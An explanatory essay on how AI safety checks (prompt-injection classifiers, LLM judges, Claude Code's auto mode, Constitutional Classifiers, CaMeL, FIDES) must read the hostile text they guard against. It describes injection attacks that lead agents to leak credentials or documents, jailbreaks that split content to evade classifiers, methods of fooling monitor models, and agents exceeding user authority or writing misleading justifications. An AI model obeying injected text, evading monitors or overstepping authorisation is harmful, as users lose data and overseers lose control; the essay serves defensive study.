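# Safety checks that must take in the content they exist to block

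## How a safety check comes to depend on the hazard it screens for

Companies that build AI systems use safeguards such as filters that block requests for weapons instructions, monitoring programs that check what a system is about to do, and tests of whether a model still holds knowledge its developers tried to remove. Many of these safeguards cannot work without contact with the hazard they exist to stop. A filter for hostile text has to read hostile text, and its developers need samples of such text to build it. This contact is often harmless, but it can let an attacker compromise the safeguard or leave behind dangerous material that someone then has to guard.

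Two safety checks in Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, can take in the hostile text they guard against. The extension lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for a user. Someone can plant text in a page that steers the model towards something the user never asked for, such as handing over bank statements. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, an undated help page, describes two automatic checks against this. One screens incoming content, so it has to read the page. The other screens each action before it runs. When Claude works without asking for approval at each step, the action check has access to the latest screenshot, including any hostile text on the screen. Anthropic can also keep a copy of that screenshot in its record of the check.

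### Models, agents and the text they read

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by predicting one short piece of text (a "token") at a time. An agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools and run in a loop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that takes a high-level goal from a person, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and continues, while people check on it far less often than it acts. Each action the agent requests, such as opening a page or running a command, is a tool call, and the text that comes back is the tool output.

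Prompt injection is text that someone places in material a model reads, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. It usually arrives through tool output. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explained why it is hard to stop by comparing it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a database field meant for data. Programmers can properly prevent SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and data differently, and the programmer can mark which is which. A language model has no such internal division. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's web page as one run of tokens and predicts the next token. David C concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should try to reduce its likelihood or impact.

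Injections have become less likely to succeed. Zhan and colleagues, whose benchmark Syed and colleagues review, got injections past an agent built on OpenAI's older GPT-4 in roughly one case in four. On a different benchmark, from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, rising to 5–6% when the attacker can adapt over 100 attempts. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable. For an agent on the open web, the higher Opus figure is probably more important, since attackers can keep trying.

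A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The attacker is usually the user, who wants something the model would otherwise refuse to give, whereas in a prompt injection the user is more often the victim.

A monitor is a model or program that reads another model's inputs, outputs or actions and gives a verdict on them. It can be a classifier, which is a model trained to sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless. Both checks in Claude in Chrome are classifiers used this way. Developers can also use a general language model as the monitor and instruct it to look for trouble. That monitor has the weakness David C described, and an attacker can write text aimed at it as well as at the agent.

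A check can let a harmful item through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). A false negative does as much damage as the attack it lets through. A single false positive does little harm, but false positives add up because nearly all items are harmless. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages and one contains an injection. A classifier that catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages will very probably catch it, but will also raise about 100 false alarms.

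People stop paying attention under that kind of load. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved roughly 93% of permission requests and took less care as the requests mounted up. A blanket rule, not a classifier, produced those requests, but the effect on the person reviewing them is much the same. The company then moved the safer approvals to an automatic mode, which catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they run.

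### Run time, build time, test time

Run-time exposure means that the check must read the suspect content while the check is running, as the page classifier in Claude in Chrome does. This kind of exposure is awkward because the attacker writes the content and has some influence over when it arrives.

Build-time exposure means that the check, or whoever builds it, needs examples or knowledge of the hazard. In its post on prompt injection defences for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes planting injections in simulated web pages during training and rewarding the model when it recognised them and refused to comply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they keep updating models in response to attacks that someone has already found. One initiative gathered over 60,000 successful attacks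 from the public. Such a collection would also help attackers, and the examples used to build classifiers for dangerous biology or chemistry may themselves be hazardous.

Test-time exposure arises because testers need the hazardous facts, or an answer key to them, to measure whether a safeguard works. To find out whether a model has lost a piece of dangerous knowledge, a tester has to probe for it and recognise it if it appears. Tests of injection defences have a milder version of this problem, because someone has to maintain a stock of working attacks. On a help page, Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks on Claude in Chrome, running Claude Opus 4.8, below 0.08% in an internal test that combines techniques already known to work. We can infer little from this figure about attacks outside that stock, and Anthropic warns on the same page that novel ones may emerge.

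Most current practice involves at least one of these exposures. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sorts developers' current safeguards into five practices. Filtering the training data and later training of the model both require knowledge of the hazard at build time. Monitoring involves exposure to the hazard at run time, and evaluations before release involve it at test time. Access control is the exception, or nearly one, because it can depend on who is asking rather than what they ask.

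### The scanner that a scanned file could take over

Antivirus software had this problem well before AI agents did. In May 2017, Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, found one in the Microsoft Malware Protection Engine, which scans files for Windows Defender and several other Microsoft products. Microsoft (2017) explained that a specially crafted file could corrupt the engine's memory during a scan and let an attacker run code under LocalSystem, a highly privileged Windows account. The attacker could then install programs, delete data or create new users with full rights.

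The file could arrive through a website, an email or an instant message, and the victim did not have to run it. The attack was quicker with real-time protection on, because the engine then scanned the file automatically. With it off, the attacker had to wait for the next scheduled scan.

eWeek quoted Ormandy's bug report, which traced the fault to a part of the engine that evaluated anything resembling JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. To judge a suspicious script, the engine interpreted it. It did so with high privileges and outside any sandbox, meaning a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. Ormandy counted flaws in the engine among the most severe possible on Windows, "due to the privilege, accessibility, and ubiquity of the service". Microsoft released a fix within three days, and when it first published the advisory it had no information that anyone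 had used the flaw against customers.

The scanner had to parse, or interpret, files from untrusted sources. Stevens (2018), in *Windows Defender's Sandbox*, pointed out that the engine contains a lot of code for reading many file formats, and that a lot of code means a lot of potential bugs. A scanner probably can't avoid this risk, because refusing to open unfamiliar files would protect it from them but make it nearly useless.

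The engine's privileges, however, were at least partly a design choice, and they made the failure serious. The same bug in a process with almost no access to the machine might have caused only one failed scan.

In October 2018, Microsoft announced that Windows Defender Antivirus could run inside a sandbox. It had split the product in two and moved the riskiest work, such as scanning untrusted input, into a process with low privileges. Disinfection, which tries to restore an infected file to its original state, stayed on the privileged side so that a compromised scanning process could not use it to tamper with files. The sandboxed process still reads hostile files, but it can do much less if one of them compromises it.

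However, Stone observed in *CVE-2021-1647*, a Project Zero analysis of a later flaw in the same engine, that the sandbox appeared to be off by default on Windows 10. Microsoft's current documentation still includes steps for administrators to turn it on. According to that documentation, scanning falls back to the privileged process when the sandbox is off, so the redesign changes nothing on those machines.

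Agent software has repeated the mistake of parsing content before asking whether the user trusts it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user had consented to anything. In the clearest case, the program read a project's settings file and acted on it before asking whether the user trusted the project. The fix delayed parsing until the user had answered.

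Microsoft could patch the 2017 bug, but prompt injection is harder to fix because confusing data with instructions is part of how language models work. This makes it more important to limit a model's privileges. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

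### Escape, reduce, relocate

With any safeguard, it is therefore worth asking what is still exposed to the hazard, what can go wrong there, and whom the users must now trust.

Harm can occur even when the hazard doesn't take over the check. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt, and in 24 of 25 runs the agent sent confidential credentials to an outside address. A classifier would have found nothing anomalous, because the instructions came from the user. Staff then shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so the investigators had put the attack where those agents could read it. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

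A design *escapes* if no part of it still needs the hazard. For example, a rule might let an agent's sandbox contact only the addresses on a short list. The rule works without reading the hostile page, its author needs no sample attacks, and a harmless request is enough to test it. Such a rule can still be insecure. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led an agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account, which the rule permitted because the list had to include Anthropic's address.

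A design *reduces* if the exposed part can do less harm than before, as with the sandboxed virus scanner. It *relocates* if another component, person or institution now carries the exposure. Anthropic gives an example in which a subordinate agent reads the untrusted content in place of the main agent and passes up only structured facts. If the main agent trusts these reports more than it would trust the raw page, because they come from inside the system, an attacker gains a new route. Relocation may still be worthwhile. An attacker can do much less with a subordinate agent that has no access to tools, so a design that uses one both relocates and reduces.

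A safeguard against one kind of exposure may not help with another. Microsoft's sandbox reduces the harm at run time but not at build time, because the company still has to study new malware to write the descriptions its scanner uses. In 2017, Microsoft was typically updating those descriptions three times a day.

A check can read hostile text and still classify it correctly, and good checks mostly do. Anthropic tested the browser extension running Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Both sets of safeguards included classifiers that had to read the attacks, but the newer set had better classifiers and a better response once they flagged something. Anthropic still regards even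 a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

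## Monitors that read hostile text, and how much they should read

Language models make convenient monitors because a developer can describe in plain English what to look for. They also have the weakness that David C described in agents: the developer's instructions and the text under inspection reach the model as one run of tokens. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a formal definition for "judges", meaning language models that grade or sort other text. They write a judgement as

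R = P_θ(X, C)

where X is the material under judgement, C is the context (instructions, grading criteria, worked examples), θ stands for the model's learned parameters and R is the verdict. On paper X and C are separate. In practice, software joins them into one sequence and the model works out its verdict from the whole of it.

Developers can put markers around X and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers and the instruction are also tokens, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. Whoever writes X therefore supplies part of the input that determines R, and can try to write text that the model treats as part of C.

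Model judges can err even without an attacker. Some favour an answer because of its position in the list, regardless of its quality. The wording of the prompt template also matters. In one benchmark that Al Masoud and colleagues cover, changing the template alone moved resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. Across the 45 studies in their review, researchers repeatedly steered model judges, including commercial ones, to verdicts that the material did not deserve.

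### Deceived or commandeered

Hostile text can cause a monitor to give the wrong verdict or, worse, let an attacker take control of it. The crafted files in the 2017 Microsoft case could give an attacker control of the scanner.

What an attacker can achieve by manipulating a monitor depends mostly on what the monitor's output can do. Suppose a monitor may answer only "yes, block" or "no, allow", and an ordinary program reads the answer and discards anything else. Even an attacker who controls the model completely can only cause a wrong answer, because the model can't open a file, send a message or pass text to another model. If the same model has tools, or writes free-form explanations that an agent then reads, the attacker can try to use these to reach the rest of the system.

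An attacker might also want to cause false alarms, since they stop legitimate work. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier makes permission decisions, the agent stops and calls in the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, the program ends. Someone who could trigger false alarms could therefore halt a long job, which is annoying but much less serious than a stolen password.

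The yes-or-no restriction covers only the model. A flaw in the ordinary code that unpacks a page or file for the monitor could still let an attacker take over the machine, as in Microsoft's case. The restriction also leads to more mistakes, because the model must answer at once, without reasoning. For that reason, designers often let a monitor write more than one word, and then have to consider who will read its output.

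### Adding readers

If one judge is easy to fool, a developer can use several and take the majority verdict. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) measured how much this helps on tasks such as comparing chatbot answers and reviewing code. An attack counted as successful if it changed a judge's score by at least two points or reversed its choice between two answers.

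The strongest attack in the thesis succeeded 73.8% of the time against the most vulnerable single judge, Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B. Individual filters reduced this to between 58% and 68%, and all the filters together reduced it to 42.1%. Committees of models did better, reducing it to 39.4% with three members, 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven. Each figure comes from about 200 attempts and has a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the difference between five and seven members may be partly noise.

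The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. If the members of a committee err independently, and each is right with a probability r above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the committee grows. For three members the majority is right with probability

3r² − 2r³

Claude 3 Opus withstood the attack about 57% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges of that quality would be right about 60% of the time, which is a small gain. With judges as weak as Gemma-3-4B, voting would lower accuracy from 26% to 17%.

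Maloyan does not credit the theorem with the result, since several of the open models fall below one half. Maloyan instead proposes that the result came from differences among the members, and presents this as a hypothesis that fits the data. An attack tuned against one open model worked on another only 50–63% of the time, so a majority could still be right even when the targeted member failed. In preliminary experiments, committees drawn from a single model family gained much less, because their members tended to fail on the same inputs.

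If the hypothesis is right, the protection depends on the attacker not having tuned the attack against the whole committee. The variety of its members would probably protect less against an attacker with enough access to do that. Seven judges also need about seven times the computation of one, although running them in parallel adds only a little delay.

A committee reduces the chance of a wrong verdict, but every member still reads the hostile text. The models in these tests are old, and current ones may well start from a lower attack success rate. But even at 19.3%, an attacker who can try again will usually get through within a few attempts.

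### Auto mode: a check that reads less

Claude Code's auto mode instead gives its main check less to read. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 as an alternative to asking the user about each risky step. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the program sorts the agent's actions. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, are allowed automatically. Edits to files inside the project are also allowed, because the user can review them afterwards with version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests, goes to a classifier. In March the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, with a fixed prompt containing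 more than twenty rules about what to block and further rules for deciding what the user has authorised.

Software strips the agent's prose and all tool outputs from the session record before the classifier receives it, leaving the user's messages and the bare actions.

The classifier does not read the agent's prose because that prose might persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a server definitely belonged to the user. Even an agent that isn't hostile can write a sincere but mistaken justification if it is too keen to finish the job.

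Tool outputs are removed from the classifier's input because hostile text enters through them. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The classifier receives the attempted action but not the file, and it can still block the action because the user did not ask for passwords to be sent to a stranger.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but exceeded what the user had authorised. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest overeager ones, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it had no record of the requests.

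The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason so that it can look for a safer route. Only the second stage has this channel to the agent, and the risk seems modest because, like the first stage, it has not read the tool outputs.

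#### Where the exposure went

Auto mode uses a separate probe to scan tool outputs (files, web pages and command results) for injections before they reach the agent. If the probe finds what looks like an attempt to take over the agent, it adds a warning to the agent's context. A deceived probe would fail to warn, or would warn about harmless text. In terms of escape, reduce and relocate, auto mode relocates the reading of tool outputs to a component that can do little harm, although the agent, which has the tools, also reads them.

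An attacker can also reach the classifier indirectly, because the agent writes its commands after reading hostile text that may influence what they contain. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent has some chance of getting past the classifier too. To succeed, the injection has to evade the probe, steer the agent, and produce an action that looks safe and authorised to a classifier that has never read the injected text.

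Subordinate agents make it harder to tell which words count as the user's. When Claude Code delegates a task, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the subordinate does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still recognisable as the main agent's choice. It checks again when the subordinate finishes, in case the subordinate read something that compromised it. A flag at that stage adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

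The stated drawback of hiding tool outputs is that the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent asks to cancel a job by a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up correctly from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this in return for resistance to injection.

#### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go.

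| | Real calls wrongly blocked (10,000) | Overeager actions missed (52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms in this sample, but it also lets more of the dangerous actions through. That is probably the right choice for a tool people use all day, because they quickly stop reading warnings.

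The 17% is the most informative of these figures and also the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it misses harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Hiding hostile text doesn't prevent these errors, because they come from misreading the user's own words, which the classifier has to see.

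In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests they wrote so that the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared system where some belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority. More than a third of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which never go to the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

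Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their tests deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The rates still show how much a miss rate can depend on the choice of cases. Lost provenance may also have contributed, since a classifier that cannot read the job list has little information for telling similar names apart. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context about the user's environment.

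#### The August results

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026 and published a larger set of tests to support the change. The company ran some of the tests and commissioned or collaborated on the rest.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only 6 did the tester refuse a command that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests,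 whereas auto mode's rate did not change.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone guarding a real project. But customers aren't very careful either, since by then Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. Auto mode therefore seems better than approving requests out of habit. The study is weaker evidence about how it compares with a reviewer who reads each command, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

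Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and the company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which is about two successes in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts. The models therefore resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, leaving very little for auto mode to prevent.

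In the same evaluation, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran with full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. So a reviewer can stop a good share of the attacks that get past the agent, at least when the agent is fairly easy to fool.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against auto mode itself, so the results may not hold for attackers who prepare for auto mode. Cat Wu of Anthropic had said in a public conversation with Willison (2026) that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Later in August, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attack outside the tested set had made Claude Code run his code in 60–80% of a small number of trials in auto mode. By his account, Anthropic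 replied that auto mode was "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Rehberger advised relying on isolation, which limits what the agent can reach whatever the classifier decides.

#### Giving the classifier more to read, from safer sources

Auto mode's classifier now reads somewhat more than it did in March. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) announced a pilot in which the company, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked auto mode and shared what it learned. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings. For instance, the classifier now receives information about whether a destination is public or private before the agent publishes code there, and about any unsaved work that a command could discard before the agent runs it.

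Apollo then tried again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were synthetic and designed to find weak spots, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

The added facts make up for some of what the monitor misses when tool outputs are hidden from it. The program looks these facts up itself rather than taking them from a page that a stranger wrote. It is usually harder for an attacker to change whether a code repository is public than to plant a sentence in a file.

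### The exchange classifier: a check that reads more

Anthropic found that the weakness in an earlier version of another safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, was that it read too little. These classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attacker is the user, who is trying to get a harmful answer out of the model. The earlier version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, and the second read the answer without the prompt.

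*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers evaded safety checks by splitting or disguising harmful content so that neither half of the conversation looked harmful by itself. These disguises usually make the model's answers worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two lower scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the model's answers.

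Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, using the whole conversation as context. If the user and the model have agreed to call a dangerous substance by an innocent name, the classifier's input includes that agreement.

Anthropic tested both systems with people who tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would draw out detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The earlier system had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, a little less than half the rate per query. The researchers had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a collection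 of ordinary conversations, so the new system's lower failure rate did not come simply from blocking more.

The counts are small enough that a split this uneven would turn up by chance about one time in four if the two systems were equally good. The queries also aren't independent, because testers build on their earlier attempts and one good idea can produce several failures.

The two systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the earlier system. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work had found that a system's strength depends largely on its classifier's strength. That is plausible, but they did not test it here.

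Other evidence supports this. Testers found four attacks that got the earlier system to answer all eight questions, and reported an average of 27 hours' work for each. They found only one such attack against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. A later version, which also reads whole exchanges, had 5 high-risk failures in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the exchange classifier. The rewards and questions had changed by then, so the comparison is loose, but it makes it less likely that the earlier result was a fluke. Specialists outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the later version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

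Reading the full exchange increased the safeguard's compute use by about 50%, mainly because a larger model now had to examine every answer. In the later version, a classifier that needs little compute reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. This design, newer models and other engineering changes together cut compute use by a factor of 5.4. The production system reduces it further with activation probes, which reuse the guarded model's internal calculations.

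### Persuasion and disguise

Reading the surrounding text makes auto mode's classifier less effective and Constitutional Classifiers more effective, because the two systems face different attacks.

Auto mode's classifier judges an agent's actions without reading what the agent or web pages say about them. A command that deletes a database does so whatever the agent has said, and most of what the agent or a web page could add is argument. Withholding that text takes away an attacker's best means of persuading the classifier, which can usually still tell what the command does.

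The exchange classifier reads the prompt along with the answer because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. Without the prompt, an answer in an improvised code is just odd prose. An attacker gains more here from disguising the content than from arguing with the classifier. Reading everything the attacker writes does leave the classifier open to persuasion. But it is trained only to spot the content it is meant to block, and it can only stop an answer, so an attacker who deceived it would gain no further control.

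The distinction is less clear when the text of a command does not show what it will do. A developer may ask an agent to clean up and rebuild a project, and the agent may propose the standard command for doing so. That command may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, because the instructions it triggers are in a separate file. Auto mode's classifier can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, since the script appears among the agent's actions, but not one that was already in the project, because the agent would have to read that script and the classifier does not receive what the agent reads.

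Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks of this type, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command but harmless hidden code. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time with no approval step and 62.7% of the time with auto mode. The researchers replaced Anthropic's classifier model with one from OpenAI and used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product customers use.

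They then varied what an approving model received.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and its observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

With more dialogue to read, the approver blocked more commands, which prevented harm but also stopped most of the harmless twins. A short report of what the command had done in a trial run let it distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. Once the approver had that report, the dialogue no longer seemed to help. The harm rate was somewhat higher with the dialogue, although the difference was about seven tasks, each run once.

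Caper, the system that produces these reports, runs each command in a sandbox with no network access and records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. If the approver objects, Caper restores the previous state. Microsoft's 2017 engine also ran suspicious scripts to judge them, but without a sandbox. Caper's trial run moves that risk into a container that can do little damage.

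The report gives the attacker less opportunity than the full dialogue would, because it is at most eight kilobytes long and consists mostly of facts about files and connections. It can still include text from a changed file, and Wu and colleagues note that an attacker might plant text there for the approver to read. Harmful code might also detect the sandbox and wait to act until it is outside. Neither of their benchmarks included an attacker who adapts to Caper, so its low harm rates were measured on hidden dangers that were not designed to evade it.

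## Keeping hostile text away from the part that acts

Auto mode keeps hostile text away from its classifier but not from the agent. Some designers have gone further and rebuilt the agent so that the model choosing the actions never reads text from strangers. If the user wants that text summarised or searched, a second model reads it, and that model can do almost nothing else.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats this as a change to the agent itself, separate from how the agent is monitored. The researchers also built a similar monitor, in which one role reads the untrusted content and another decides the verdict, but they left it out of their comparison.

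### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison advises assuming that it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, carries out the actions and passes material between the two models.

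Suppose the user wants a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name, such as $VAR1, and returns only that name. When the privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1, the controller puts the text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends a command to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user without passing it to the privileged model.

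Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only sorts text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can check that the model's answer is exactly one of the permitted words before passing it on.

The quarantined model reads the hostile text so that the privileged model doesn't have to, and like any reader without tools, it can do less harm if the text manipulates it. Willison still called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. A manipulated summary might also persuade the user to do something unwise.

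### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

The pattern also has a gap that Willison had not noticed. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the gap and presents CaMeL, a system that addresses it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the problem with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and hostile text in the notes could make it return a different one. The document would then go to the wrong person even though the privileged model had planned everything correctly.

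CaMeL keeps the two models and adds labels to the data. Take the request "Send the quarterly report to the address in Dana's last email". The privileged model receives this sentence and a description of the available tools, and writes the whole plan as a short program before the system fetches anything. Simplified, it might be:

```
email   = get_last_email(sender="Dana")
address = quarantined_model("Find the email address", email, type=EmailAddress)
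report  = get_file("quarterly report")
send_email(to=address, subject="Quarterly report", attachment=report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. Suppose Dana's email includes a forwarded message in which someone has planted hostile text.

| Step | What the hostile text can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the email | Nothing, as no model has read it yet | Which email the system fetches |
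| Find the address | The value of `address` | The type of answer, which must be an email address |
| Fetch the report | Nothing | Which file the system fetches |
| Send the email | The recipient | The subject, the attachment and the number of emails |

The planted text can't make the agent delete files or change a password, because the plan has no such step. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted input determines which actions the program can take and in what order. The text can still redirect the report, which is a data-flow attack that the labels are meant to guard against.

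*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026), a later extension of the system, explains that CaMeL's labels record where each value came from and who may read it. Values derived from other values inherit their labels, so `address` counts as untrusted because `email` does. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call after checking its arguments and their labels. A sensible policy here would automatically allow emails only to recipients the user already trusts. If Dana's email gives an unfamiliar address, the system can stop and ask the user.

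A label records where the address came from, but not whether it is correct. A genuine new address and a planted one from the same email get the same label, so the policy must treat them alike. A user who is asked to confirm the address may not know whether it is correct without checking with Dana. And if the policy allows sending to anyone in the user's address book, hostile text could still get the report sent to the wrong colleague.

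### Combining labels: FIDES

Tracking labels in this way is called information-flow control, and computer scientists were working on it in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data x has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Anything derived from both x and y is untrusted if either of them is, and its permitted readers are

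readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an undated post, gives an example with no attacker. An assistant working for Alex reads an email from Priya that contains sales figures and another from Marco, who wants the figures. Its reply draws on both emails, so the permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The assistant therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own authority.

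FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call. The first allows an action with consequences only if its inputs are trusted, although a developer can relax this for particular arguments. For example, the developer might require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body. The second allows data x to go to a group of recipients R only if all of them may read it (R ⊆ readers(x)). This rule covers only direct transfers of data, so someone who can observe which tools the agent calls might still infer a little about what it has read.

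CaMeL writes its plan in one go, whereas FIDES chooses each action after the previous one has finished. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can open the variable, but doing so makes its whole context untrusted, and the rules block most consequential actions from then on.

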